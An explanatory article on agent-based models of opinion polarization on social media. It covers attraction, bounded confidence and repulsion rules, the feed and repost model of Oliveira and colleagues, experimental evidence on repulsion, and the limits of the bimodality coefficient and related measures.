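# How feed filters and the supply of new content split simulated opinions into two camps

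## Simulated opinions, social feeds and echo chambers

Agent-based models of social media simulate many artificial users who post, read and repost content and shift their opinions in response to what they read. Researchers use them to study when a population with mixed views drifts into agreement, when it divides into opposed camps, and how much the platform's rules affect the outcome. Sometimes changing a single setting is enough to change the result. In *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, Oliveira, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2025) simulated the same network of 1,000 users with two different shares of new content. When every item that users took up was new, their opinions gathered around the middle of the scale. When only about a tenth of the items were new and the rest came from what users had already received, the network split into two dense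 groups with largely opposite opinions.

No rule in that program tells anyone to join a camp. An agent-based model consists of a list of individuals (the agents), a few simple rules for what each of them does, and a loop that applies the rules repeatedly, in this case 100,000 times. The researcher then looks at the pattern across the whole population. The method suits the study of opinion because many small influences, passing through a network, can add up to an outcome nobody intended. But in *Models of Social Influence*, a review of the field, Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) point out that reproducing a pattern on a computer explains little unless the researcher also knows which rule produced it.

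### Opinions as numbers

In Oliveira and colleagues' model, each user holds one opinion on one issue, represented by a number from −1 to 1, where the two ends are the most extreme positions on either side. Some questions fit this scale better than others. Flache and colleagues give the example of the right speed limit for a highway, where people can differ by a little or a lot and can settle on a value in between. A favourite band or a political party is harder to place on a line, and for such choices some modellers use separate categories, so that two people either agree or disagree.

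A modeller who represents opinions as numbers has to decide how reading another person's opinion affects the reader's own. Much of the literature uses one of three assumptions. To see how they differ, suppose Ana's opinion is −0.9, Ben's is 0.3 and Cleo's is 0.6.

Under attraction, people move towards the opinions they encounter. If each of the three adopts the average of the group, they all end up at 0, which moves Ana almost half the length of the scale. According to Flache and colleagues, attraction alone always leads to consensus, even in large populations and however far apart people start, as long as the network has no isolated parts.

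Bounded confidence adds the rule that people respond only to opinions within a set distance of their own. With a limit of 0.5, Ben and Cleo, who are 0.3 apart, average to 0.45. Ana is 1.2 away from Ben and further from Cleo, so she and the other two no longer influence each other, and she stays at −0.9. The group will hold these two positions forever, even though nobody has pushed anybody away.

Repulsion is the assumption that reading a distant enough opinion pushes the reader's own opinion away from it. Suppose each person moves 0.1 towards anyone less than 1 away, and 0.1 away from anyone further off. When Ben and Cleo read Ana, Ben moves from 0.3 to 0.4 and Cleo from 0.6 to 0.7. Ana moves to −1, the end of the scale, after reading either of them. Ben and Cleo keep drawing each other together while Ana keeps pushing them both upwards, until both reach 1.

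| Assumption | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinions | −0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Attraction only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded confidence, limit of 0.5 | −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Attraction when near, repulsion when far | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show different kinds of division. Bounded confidence can preserve a gap that existed at the start, but it can never make anyone more extreme than the most extreme person already present. Repulsion can push people past that limit. Oliveira and colleagues use both attraction and repulsion and choose between them at random, with repulsion more likely the further the post lies from the reader's opinion.

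Conclusions about platforms depend heavily on whether a model assumes that distant opinions attract or repel. A feed that hides distant opinions removes the only force that could bring the two sides together if those opinions attract, but removes the force driving them apart if they repel. *Polarization on Social Media* demonstrates this with an agent-based model in which personalised feeds raise or lower polarisation depending on how users respond to what they see.

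### The parts of a simulated platform

Ana, Ben and Cleo could all read each other, but users of a simulated platform cannot, because they are connected by a follower network, whose one-way links carry posts from authors to their followers. In the two runs described above, each user began with about ten followers on average, and the links were random.

Each round, the program picks a user at random. The user considers an item with a fixed opinion and decides whether to post it. The item may be new, or it may come from the user's feed, in which case posting it is a repost. A recommendation rule, which represents the platform's algorithm, then sets the probability that each follower receives the post, based on how far apart the author's and the follower's opinions are. Followers who receive the post shift their opinions towards it or away from it. Finally, a follower may unfollow the author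 and follow a random stranger instead. This is more likely the more the follower and author disagree.

The word "feed" means different things in different models. On a commercial platform, it usually means a list that an algorithm ranks by how likely it predicts the user is to click, like or reply. In Oliveira and colleagues' model, the feed is a short memory of items the user has received, with the latest at the top. When the memory is full, the bottom item drops out to make room for a new one. In the two runs described above, the memory held one item. A user who reposts takes the top item. All the selection happens earlier, when the recommendation rule lets a post through or blocks it, with a probability that does not depend on what the user is likely to click. Results for this kind of feed therefore may not hold for a ranked one.

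### Two peaks, echo chambers, filter bubbles and dislike

People who worry about online polarisation may mean any of four conditions, and the models can help explain only some of them.

In one sense, a population is polarized when a histogram of how many people hold each position has two peaks. This definition doesn't depend on friendships or algorithms. *An Adaptive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks* (2021) explains that work on bounded confidence uses "polarized" for exactly two clusters of opinion and "fragmented" for three or more. The psychologists' term "group polarization" can cause some confusion because it refers to a whole group drifting towards one extreme, which produces a single peak.

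An echo chamber is a group whose members share a view and are mostly linked to each other. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace the term to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They credit "filter bubble" to the writer Eli Pariser, who used it more narrowly to mean personalised recommendation that surrounds people with content similar to their beliefs. A person can build an echo chamber without an algorithm by following only like-minded friends, and an algorithm could put someone who follows all sorts of people in a filter bubble. Scholars often blur the two, and Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for both, partly because Sunstein's later work brought algorithms into the concept. The distinction is easier to keep in a simulation, where the echo chamber shows up in the follower network and the filter bubble in the recommendation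 rule.

Political scientists call dislike of the other side affective polarisation. Treuillier, Lagier and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining a Better Understanding of Online Polarization*, distinguish it from ideological polarisation, which concerns the positions people hold. Two voters may differ only slightly on taxes and still detest each other's parties. Oliveira and colleagues' model has no quantity for liking or disliking, so a simulated population split between −1 and 1 is not evidence about hostility.

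Opinions can form two peaks without echo chambers. Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization*, ran an earlier version of the model on random networks in which users could not change their connections. In some runs, everyone ended up in one of two opinion groups but still had contacts in both. The neighbours of people in one group had about the same average opinion as the neighbours of people in the other.

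Holme and Newman (2006) model the reverse case in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*. Their simulated people start with many different opinions, which are labels rather than points on a line. At each step, the program picks a person and either moves one of their links to someone who already agrees with them or has them copy a neighbour's opinion. The process stops when no one is linked to anyone they disagree with. One set of runs used 3,200 people, with four links per person and about ten people holding each opinion at the start. When links moved in fewer than about 46% of steps, one giant like-minded community formed. When they moved more often, the population broke into many small communities, each unanimous and cut off from the rest. These communities are echo chambers, but there are far too many of them to make two camps.

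Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found a milder split with one combination of rules. Opinions were spread almost evenly across the −1 to 1 scale, with only a slight tendency towards two peaks, but most users had neighbours on their own side of zero.

Confusing these conditions also affects the evidence on real platforms. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found that the results tend to depend on what is measured. Studies of whether similar people connect to each other often support the echo chamber hypothesis, while studies of the content people encounter across all the media they use tend to challenge it. In another review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues (2022) found that echo chambers are less widespread than people commonly assume, that the filter bubble hypothesis has no support, and that the evidence on polarisation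 is mixed.

### From averaging to algorithms

The earliest formal models of opinion, which began with the psychologist John French in 1956, relied only on attraction, meaning that people averaged their views with those of others. These models regularly produced consensus, but field studies of real communities kept finding opinions clustered around two peaks. In 1964 Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce such divisions.

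Bounded confidence is one explanation for how opinions split into camps. In Deffuant, Neau and colleagues' *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), two random people meet at each step, and their opinions move closer only if they differ by less than a threshold. The group was interested in how farmers take up environmentally friendly practices under European agricultural policy, not in social media. A companion paper, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues' *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, gives a rule of thumb for how many clusters form. If opinions range from 0 to 1, the number is roughly one divided by twice the threshold, so a threshold of 0.2 leaves two. But a few open-minded people can undo this split. When Weisbuch and colleagues gave 8 people out of 200 a threshold of 0.4 and everyone else 0.2, two large clusters formed, and then those 8 slowly drew them together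 into one.

In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, Hegselmann and Krause (2002) had everyone update at once, each person taking the average of all opinions within a confidence limit of their own. They started with 625 random opinions on the same 0 to 1 scale. A confidence limit of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 produced consensus. The two camps formed even though a chain of nearby opinions connected everybody at the start, and Hegselmann and Krause traced how that chain breaks. People at the extremes have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch together. The bunches then attract people from the thinner stretches nearby, including some from the centre. Eventually a gap wider than the confidence limit opens in the middle, and the two sides can no longer influence each other.

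In all of this work, the pattern of possible contacts stayed fixed. Holme and Newman let it change along with the opinions, which introduced unfollowing to the models. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues later added a rule between author and reader to represent the platform's algorithm, and combined it with attraction, repulsion and the option of dropping a contact. Their users had no feed, and every post began as a new item from outside. Oliveira and colleagues added the feed and the repost, so the same few items could keep circulating.

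## How one post is made, read and answered in the model

All the results from this family of models come from repeating one short routine between a hundred thousand and a hundred million times, depending on the experiment. The routine has five steps: activating, posting, receiving, realigning and rewiring. These names come from *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users* (de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno, 2023). The original paper by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called posting "transmission" and receiving "distribution", according to the software description in *Dynamical opinion clusters exploration suite* (de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno, 2025). Later versions of the model use one-way follows instead of the original's mutual friendships, but the rules for posting and for changing opinions are the same.

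### Following one post

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues illustrate the routine with a user at −0.9 who comes across an item at −0.4. Ana, from the example in the previous section, also has an opinion of −0.9. Suppose that Ben, at 0.3, and Cleo, at 0.6, both follow her.

The program picks Ana at random. It then draws an opinion for the new item, with every value from −1 to 1 equally likely, and gets −0.4. This is 0.5 from Ana's opinion, so the posting rule in the illustration gives her a 50% chance of posting the item. If she doesn't post it, the round ends and nobody's opinion changes.

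Suppose she posts it and the recommendation rule shows it to both followers. Ben is 0.7 from the item, so it has a 35% chance of repelling him and a 65% chance of attracting him. Cleo is 1 away, so each outcome has a 50% chance. Say the item attracts Ben, who moves from 0.3 to 0.2, and repels Cleo, who moves from 0.6 to 0.7. Ana stays at −0.9, because posting never changes the poster's opinion.

Rewiring is the last step. A reader can unfollow the poster only if the post has just repelled them and their opinions are more than 1 apart. The probability is then cos²(πx/2), where x is the distance between the two opinions, and it rises from 0% at a distance of 1 to 100% at a distance of 2. The program uses the opinions after the repulsion, according to the documentation on PyPI's *DOCES* page, where the modellers distribute their code. Cleo is now 1.6 from Ana, so there is a 65% chance that she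 unfollows Ana and follows a randomly chosen user instead. At 1.5, her distance before reading the post, the chance would have been 50%. Ben keeps following Ana however much they disagree, because this post attracted him.

The evidence behind the rewiring rule is weak. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues cite a study which found that Twitter users were less likely to unfollow people who had acknowledged them, but that finding isn't directly about disagreement. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* is more relevant. In one of its field experiments, the researchers randomly assigned users to gain a bot follower from their own political side, the other side or neither, and the paper links political sorting on the platform to people blocking accounts from the other side. However, blocking a stranger who has started following you differs from unfollowing an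 account you chose to follow.

### What users choose to post

The rule in Ana's example is conflicting posting. A user with opinion b posts an item with opinion θ with probability

cos²(π|θ − b|/2)

The probability that a user shares an item is 1 when the item matches the user's opinion, falls to 0 at a distance of 1, and rises back to 1 at a distance of 2. This represents people who share what they strongly agree with, and who also share what they strongly oppose in order to argue against it.

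Aligned posting uses the same formula up to a distance of 1 and sets the probability of posting to zero beyond that. Users who follow this rule never pass on anything from the other side, even to criticise it. De Arruda and colleagues gave the rule to zealots, users who never change their minds, in their 2023 paper. Under uniform posting, the probability is always 1, which represents people who post whatever they come across without paying attention to it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also tried a mixed population, in which each user got one of the three rules at random and kept it for the whole run.

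| Distance from user to item | Conflicting | Aligned | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.9 | 98% | 0% | 100% |

Conflicting and aligned posting differ only for users away from the centre. Someone at 0 is never more than 1 from any item, so they behave the same under both rules. Someone at 0.5 has at most an even chance of posting an item to oppose it, and the chance is that high only when the item is at −1. A user at 1 always posts an item at −1 to oppose it. In this model, therefore, extremists do most of the spreading of the other side's material.

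Readers respond to the item itself, whatever the poster thinks of it. Suppose Ana detests an item at 0.9 and posts it to complain. Cleo, at 0.6, is only 0.3 from the item, so it has an 85% chance of attracting her, which would move her to 0.7. If it does, Ana's complaint has pushed Cleo further from Ana. The model cannot represent what Ana wrote above the link, though real readers may well take it into account. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, criticise empirical studies of echo chambers for not separating negative interactions from positive ones. The model separates them when users decide what to post, but not when they read.

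### When a post attracts and when it repels

An item at θ repels a reader at b with probability |θ − b|/2 and attracts them otherwise. Either way, the reader moves by a fixed step, Δ. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues set Δ to 0.1 after trial and error, because larger steps blurred the final pattern and smaller ones took too long to reach it. If a step would carry the reader past −1 or 1, the program stops them at that end of the scale.

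According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), models with numerical opinions typically switch repulsion on only once disagreement passes some threshold. In this model, the chance of repulsion rises gradually with disagreement, so even an item 0.2 away repels one reader in ten. Because the step size is fixed, readers can also overshoot items close to their own opinion. If an item at 0.31 attracts Ben, who is at 0.3, he moves to 0.4.

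The average effect of a single delivered post is easy to work out. Call the distance between item and reader d. The reader moves Δ towards the item with probability 1 − d/2 and Δ away from it with probability d/2, so the average movement towards it is

Δ(1 − d/2) − Δ(d/2) = Δ(1 − d)

On average, a post draws the reader's opinion closer if the distance d between the two is below 1, which is half the length of the scale, and pushes it away if d is above 1. At a distance of 0.5, the opinion moves 0.05 towards the post on average, and at 1.5 it moves 0.05 away.

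### The average effect of new items

Readers don't get a random sample of items, because posters select them. To find how one user influences another over many posts, it helps to average over everything the poster might come across. Let the poster's opinion be c and the reader's b. A new item is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, so each possible θ counts in proportion to the chance that the poster posts it:

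average movement = ½ ∫ cos²(π(θ − c)/2) · s · Δ(1 − |θ − b|) dθ, for θ from −1 to 1

Here s is +1 for items above the reader on the scale and −1 for items below, so a positive answer means the reader moves up.

The squared cosine equals ½ + ½cos(π(θ − c)), which splits the integral into two parts. The constant ½ contributes nothing. A reader at 0.8, for instance, has few items above them to pull them up, but the items far below push them up as well, and together these exactly balance the pull from items a little below. The same is true for a reader anywhere on the scale. Only the cosine part survives, and it gives

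average movement = −(Δ/2π) · sin(π(b − c))

This is the average per item that the poster considers, assuming that the reader is shown everything the poster posts. Under conflicting posting, users post half of the new items they consider, so the average per post that reaches the reader is twice as large, −(Δ/π) · sin(π(b − c)). The recommendation rule changes how often posts reach the reader, but it doesn't change this second average, because the rule depends on the two users' opinions and not on the item.

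The sine moves the reader towards the poster if the two users are less than 1 apart, and away if they are more than 1 apart. With Δ at 0.1, the effect is strongest at distances of 0.5 and 1.5, where each post that arrives moves the reader by an average of 0.032, about a third of a step. At a distance of exactly 1, the average movement is zero, but any small change in the distance tends to grow.

A user's hostile posts help to drive the other side away. For example, if a poster is at −0.6 and a reader is at 0.8, the items the poster likes are mostly more than 1 away from the reader, so they tend to push the reader up. The items the poster opposes most are close to 1, on the reader's side of the scale, and they also tend to pull the reader up. The poster rarely posts items around 0.4, which could have drawn the reader back towards the middle.

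How aligned posting changes the averages depends on the users' opinions. The table gives the average movement of a reader at 0.8 for each new item a poster considers, with Δ = 0.1. Negative numbers are movements down the scale, towards the centre.

| Poster's opinion | Conflicting | Aligned | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.0088 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.0159 | −0.0167 | 0 |
| −0.6 | +0.0151 | +0.0129 | 0 |

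For users who disagree, the two selective rules give similar results. Aligned posting still pushes the pair in the bottom row apart, because a poster at −0.6 keeps posting items far from the reader's opinion. The important difference is in the top row, where poster and reader already agree. They have no average effect on each other under conflicting posting, but under aligned posting each pulls the other towards the centre by 0.088Δ per item considered.

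That pull arises because the scale ends at 1. A user at 0.8 can find agreeable items anywhere from −0.2 to 1, and most of that range lies below 0.8. Most of the agreeable items the user posts therefore come from below 0.8 and draw like-minded readers down. Under conflicting posting, the same user also posts items between −1 and −0.2 to oppose them, and these push like-minded readers back up. Under aligned posting, the user doesn't post those items, so the downward pull remains. It is about twelve times weaker for two users at 0.4 and disappears at 0. At 0.8 it amounts to roughly a quarter of a step per post received, so four posts move a reader by about 0.1. A camp whose members read only each other's new posts could therefore stay at 0.8 under conflicting posting, but would drift inwards under aligned posting.

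These calculations use the published equations but ignore the clipping at the ends of the scale, which matters for anyone within one step of −1 or 1. A reader at exactly 1 can only stay there or move inwards, because clipping stops repulsion from moving them past 1. When the poster is also at 1, the formula gives an average movement of zero, but in the program half of the new items that arrive move the reader to 0.9. The calculations also cover only new content. Other people have already chosen which items to repost, so reposted items are no longer spread evenly over the scale.

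Even so, the averages fit what Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found when they showed every post to all of the poster's contacts and did not allow rewiring. Conflicting posting ended with two peaks of opinion, aligned posting with one, and uniform posting with opinions spread evenly. When they allowed rewiring, conflicting posting also tended towards a single peak, probably because rewiring cuts only links between users whose opinions are more than 1 apart, which are the links that push opinions further apart.

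### Do people move away from opposing views?

Much of this depends on repulsion, for which Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues mainly cite a field experiment on Twitter. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposite side, though participants did not know that in advance. All respondents rated ten policy statements on a seven-point scale before and after the month.

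Republicans invited to follow the liberal bot became more conservative by an average of 0.12 points, including those who declined. For the 53 who correctly answered every question about the bot's tweets, the estimate was 0.60 points. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 to 0.14 points, but this change was not statistically significant.

This gives the model some support, but on one side only, whereas the model's rule treats both sides alike. The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare. The 0.12 shift took a month and is 2% of the length of a seven-point scale, while one repelling post in the model moves a reader by 5% of the scale. This difference does not rule the model out, because a round of the simulation has no fixed length in real time. A bigger problem is that Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the shift. They could not rule out that it came from seeing more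 politics of any kind, and they suggest that hostility to elites may have made it worse, since the bots retweeted only prominent accounts. The model rests on a more specific claim, that the distance between a message and its reader determines which way the reader moves.

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, had already tested in the laboratory whether people move away from opinions that are far from their own, and found no sign that they do. In their first experiment, 89 students in Groningen gave their opinions on a range of issues on a scale from 0 to 100, and then saw one other person's opinion on one issue at a time. They moved about 3 points further towards that opinion for every extra 10 points of distance. The students who moved away were mainly those who had almost agreed with the other person.

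The second experiment, with 100 students, was also designed to make people dislike the person whose opinion they saw, for example by revealing that this person had betrayed them in a game. The manipulation made little difference. On first seeing the other person's opinion, 33% moved towards it, 9% moved away and 58% did not move, compared with 35%, 7% and 58% without the manipulation.

These results count against other parts of the model's rule as well as repulsion. In the model, the average pull towards an item weakens with its distance from the reader, while in the laboratory the movement towards others grew with distance. The model also moves every reader after every post, unless they are already at the end of the scale, whereas most of the students stayed where they were. However, Takács and colleagues deliberately kept group labels out of the experiment, and anonymous strangers in a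 laboratory may not provoke people the way a rival party does.

*Polarization on Social Media* reports a more recent experiment in which people recruited through Facebook gave their opinions before and after reading arguments from different ideological positions. Readers mostly moved towards the arguments, and more so when they saw the source as ideologically similar. There was weak evidence of repulsion, but only where disagreement was very large. These results fit the model better than the Groningen results do, because dissimilar sources were less persuasive. But they still give little reason to think that an item half a scale away repels as many people as it attracts.

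Evidence from whole feeds is no clearer. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. Cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third gave people more content from the other side but had no measurable effect on how extreme their views were. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from the opposing side reduced affective polarisation. But affective polarisation is dislike of the other side, which the model leaves out.

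Simulated people can react against opposing views more readily than real people do. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026), language models played people discussing vaccines, and they often moved further away from opposing views after encountering them. This is evidence about how language models play someone in an argument, and it can't settle how people behave.

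Together, the experiments are consistent with repulsion being rarer than the model assumes, and perhaps limited to very distant or partisan sources. The model's behaviour is sensitive to how often repulsion occurs. Suppose an item repelled readers half as often, with probability |θ − b|/4. The average movement towards it would then be Δ(1 − d/2), which is positive at every distance short of the full length of the scale, so some posts would still repel some readers, but none would repel on average. Conflicting posting would also no longer hold a camp in place. Two users at 0.8 would draw each other towards the centre by about 0.015 for each new item considered, faster than under aligned posting with the original rule, because the items they posted to attack would now tend to attract their allies.

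## How a simulation tells two camps from one

The histogram of users' opinions at the end of a run shows whether two camps survived or merged. A single histogram is easy to judge by eye, but some experiments with this model involve a thousand runs for every combination of settings, so the researchers need a numerical measure. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues and Oliveira and colleagues both use the bimodality coefficient (BC), and they treat values above 5/9 (about 0.556) as a sign of two peaks.

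### The bimodality coefficient

The coefficient combines two descriptions of a distribution's shape, skewness and kurtosis. To calculate them, take each user's distance from the average opinion and divide it by the standard deviation, a common measure of how widely opinions spread. Skewness is the average of the cubes of these scaled distances. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and usually moves away from zero when one tail is longer than the other. Kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers, so it depends heavily on the few users who are furthest out. The full formula is

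BC = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3)))

where g is the skewness, k is the kurtosis minus 3, and n is the number of users. With 1,000 users the long term in the denominator is 3.009. For networks of this size or larger, the coefficient is therefore almost exactly

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Suppose half the users are at −1 and half at 1. The average is 0 and everyone is one standard deviation from it, so the kurtosis is 1, the skewness is 0 and the coefficient is 1, its maximum. In a normal distribution, most users are close to the average and a few are far away. Those few raise the kurtosis to 3, which gives a coefficient of 1/3. Opinions spread evenly over the scale have a kurtosis of 9/5 and a coefficient of 5/9.

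The threshold is the value for this last case, the uniform distribution, although Oliveira and colleagues describe it as an empirical result. There is also a mathematical reason to use it. Klaassen and van Es (2023) explain in *Inference via the Skewness-Kurtosis Set* that a symmetric distribution with one peak always has a kurtosis of at least 9/5, so its coefficient can't exceed 5/9. A symmetric distribution that scores higher therefore does not have a single peak. This guarantee doesn't hold for lopsided distributions.

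### Where the coefficient goes wrong

*Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) traces the coefficient to a 1990 manual for the statistics software SAS, where it appeared under the heading "Miscellaneous Formulas". According to SAS's current documentation, *The CLUSTER Procedure*, values above 0.555 "can indicate" two or more peaks. The table shows why the coefficient should be interpreted with caution. All the values are for large populations.

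| Distribution of opinions | Skewness² | Kurtosis | BC | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | 3 | 0.33 | One |
| Even spread | 0 | 1.8 | 0.56 | None |
| Two spikes, 50% and 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | Two |
| Two spikes, 95% and 5% | 17.05 | 18.05 | 1 | Two, very unequal |
| Exponential | 4 | 9 | 0.56 | One |
| 50% at −1, the rest spread evenly | 0.86 | 2.38 | 0.78 | One |
| 80% at −1, the rest spread evenly | 5.63 | 7.38 | 0.90 | One |
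| Two equal bell curves, 3 standard deviations apart | 0 | 2.04 | 0.49 | Two |

The bimodality coefficient is always 1 for a population with only two opinions, however few people hold one of them. This follows from an inequality that Karl Pearson published: kurtosis is never less than skewness squared plus 1, and the two are equal only when there are exactly two values. A 95 to 5 split is close to consensus, but it gets the same score as an even split. The distance between the camps makes no difference either, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. If half the users were at 0.50 and half at 0.51, the coefficient would still be 1.

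Lopsided distributions with a single peak can also have a high coefficient. An exponential distribution, which is highest at one end and falls steadily, has a coefficient of exactly 5/9, and more skewed distributions can exceed that. Klaassen and van Es work out the moments for a population with half its members at one end and the other half spread evenly, and these moments give a coefficient of 0.78. With 80% at that end, the coefficient rises to 0.90, even though the population is closer to agreement.

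Simulated opinions can easily take such shapes because the program stops users at −1 and 1, where they can pile up. Limits can have a similar effect in models of mood. In *The Affective Ising Model*, a simulated process without limits gave coefficients near 0.4 whatever the real mood data looked like, while a version with a bounded scale could produce larger ones.

Pfister and colleagues use four invented sets of 100 values to illustrate the problem. One set is heavily skewed and has a single peak, yet the bimodality coefficient classifies it as bimodal. Another is very similar but has a second peak, and its coefficient is lower. The second peak makes the distribution less skewed, which lowers the coefficient unless the kurtosis falls enough to compensate.

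The coefficient can also miss real camps. Two equal groups centred on −0.3 and 0.3, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, produce a histogram with an obvious dip in the middle, over a third lower than the peaks, but the coefficient is only 0.49. The groups' centres would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations apart for it to pass 5/9. According to SAS, distributions with very heavy tails also have small coefficients, regardless of how many peaks they have.

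According to Pfister and colleagues, a value of the bimodality coefficient can't be given a significance level, because nobody can derive the coefficient's probability distribution. They suggest using it alongside Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the data depart from the closest distribution with one peak. They recommend checking skewness and kurtosis separately and looking at the histogram if the two measures disagree.

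Klaassen and van Es offer a stricter test that also uses skewness and kurtosis. If kurtosis minus squared skewness is below 1.512, the distribution cannot have a single peak, however lopsided it is. This test avoids the false alarms in the table but misses more real camps. It detects two equal bell curves only when they are at least about 5 standard deviations apart.

### Uneven camps

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues noticed that the coefficient worked poorly when one peak was much larger than the other. They added a measure called balance (β), the number of users on the smaller side of zero divided by the number on the larger side. An even split has a balance of 1, and a 95 to 5 split has 0.05. Balance was high in most of their simulations, so very unequal camps probably account for few of their high coefficients.

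Balance alone cannot detect peaks, because a bell curve centred on zero also has a balance of 1. It also depends on zero being the right place to divide users. If half the users are at 0.2 and half at 0.9, there are two equal camps, but the balance is 0.

The two measures can mislead even when used together. Suppose half the users are at −0.01 and the rest are spread evenly from there to 1. The balance is 0.98 and the coefficient is 0.78, which strongly suggests two equal camps, but a histogram would show only one peak, just below zero.

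### Who follows whom

Neither number uses the follower network, so neither can show whether two camps are also echo chambers. To check this, the modellers plot each user as a point. The horizontal position is the user's own opinion, and the vertical position is the average opinion of the people they follow, or of their friends in the original version of the model.

Echo chambers appear as two clusters, one at the top right and one at the bottom left, because people on each side follow others on that side. Consensus appears as a single cluster. If members of two camps mostly follow their opponents, the clusters are at the top left and bottom right. If everyone follows a similar mixture of people, the points form a horizontal band. The average hides some detail, since a user who follows only centrists and a user who follows equal numbers of people at −1 and 1 both have a vertical position of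 0.

De Arruda and colleagues introduced the homophilic bimodality coefficient to turn this map into a number. They rotate the map by 45 degrees and calculate the ordinary bimodality coefficient (BC) along the diagonal that runs from bottom left to top right. This is the same as adding each user's opinion to the average opinion of those they follow and calculating the BC of the sums, since rescaling the values doesn't change the BC.

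For example, a user at 0.8 whose contacts average 0.7 gets a sum of 1.5, and a user at −0.8 whose contacts average −0.7 gets −1.5, so the camps stay far apart. If the same two users followed their opponents instead, with contacts averaging −0.7 and 0.7, their sums would be 0.1 and −0.1, and the two camps would almost merge.

De Arruda and colleagues published four test cases:

| Test case | BC | Homophilic BC |
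|---|---|---|
| Echo chambers | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| Consensus | 0.237 | 0.226 |
| Two camps whose members follow opponents | 0.961 | 0.415 |
| Two camps in an undivided network | 0.961 | 0.926 |

The first case comes from a simulation with 10,000 users. Its ordinary coefficient is only just above the threshold of 5/9, and the homophilic coefficient, which also includes the network, gives a clearer result. Including the network helps most in the third case, where the ordinary coefficient is close to its maximum but the homophilic one is below 5/9.

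De Arruda and colleagues acknowledge that the new measure doesn't help in the last case, where everyone follows a balanced mixture of both camps. The average opinion of each person's contacts is then close to zero, so adding it changes almost nothing. A high homophilic coefficient therefore rules out camps whose members mainly follow the other camp, but it does not prove that echo chambers exist. De Arruda and colleagues also warn that a value above 5/9 does not mean the network has exactly two groups, since several clusters can produce it. Because the calculation ends with an ordinary BC, lopsided distributions can still distort the result.

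One solution is to measure the network separately. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) calculate the share of each user's follow links that lead to people with similar opinions, and average it over all users. They then rescale the average so that 0 is what a random starting network would give and 1 means that every link joins similar people. They use another index, based on the distances between all pairs of users, to measure how far the whole population has divided. With their limit of 0.45 on the difference between similar opinions, two equal camps at −1 and 1 would score below 0.2 on the network measure if links were random, and 1 if no links joined the camps. The homophilic coefficient would be close to 1 in both cases.

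### L-moments

Oliveira and colleagues also track how distributions change during a run with L-skewness and L-kurtosis. These measure much the same things as ordinary skewness and kurtosis, but they use the gaps between a few randomly chosen users instead of cubes and fourth powers. Hosking (2005), in *Some Theory and Practical Uses of Trimmed L-moments*, gives the definitions:

- Pick two users at random. Half the average gap between them is the L-scale, a measure of spread.
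- Pick three and put their opinions in order. Subtract the lower gap from the upper gap, average the result over many draws, and divide by 3. Dividing again by the L-scale gives the L-skewness.
- Pick four and put them in order. Take the gap between the outer two and subtract three times the gap between the middle two. Average this, divide by 4, and divide by the L-scale to get the L-kurtosis.

If opinions are spread evenly, four users picked at random are equally spaced on average. The gap between the outermost two is then three times the gap between the middle two, so the L-kurtosis is 0.

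If half the users are at −1 and half at 1, four random users split two and two in 3/8 of draws. The gap between the highest and lowest users and the gap between the middle two are then both 2, so the calculation gives 2 − 6 = −4. In half of draws, the users split three and one. The middle two then agree, so the result is 2. In the remaining 1/8, all four agree and the result is 0. The average is −0.5, and a quarter of that is −0.125. Dividing by the L-scale of 0.5 gives an L-kurtosis of −1/4, the lowest value possible.

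| Distribution of opinions | L-skewness | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0 | 0.12 |
| Even spread | 0 | 0 |
| Two spikes, 50% and 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Two spikes, 95% at −1 and 5% at 1 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 50% at −1, the rest spread evenly | 0.375 | 0 |

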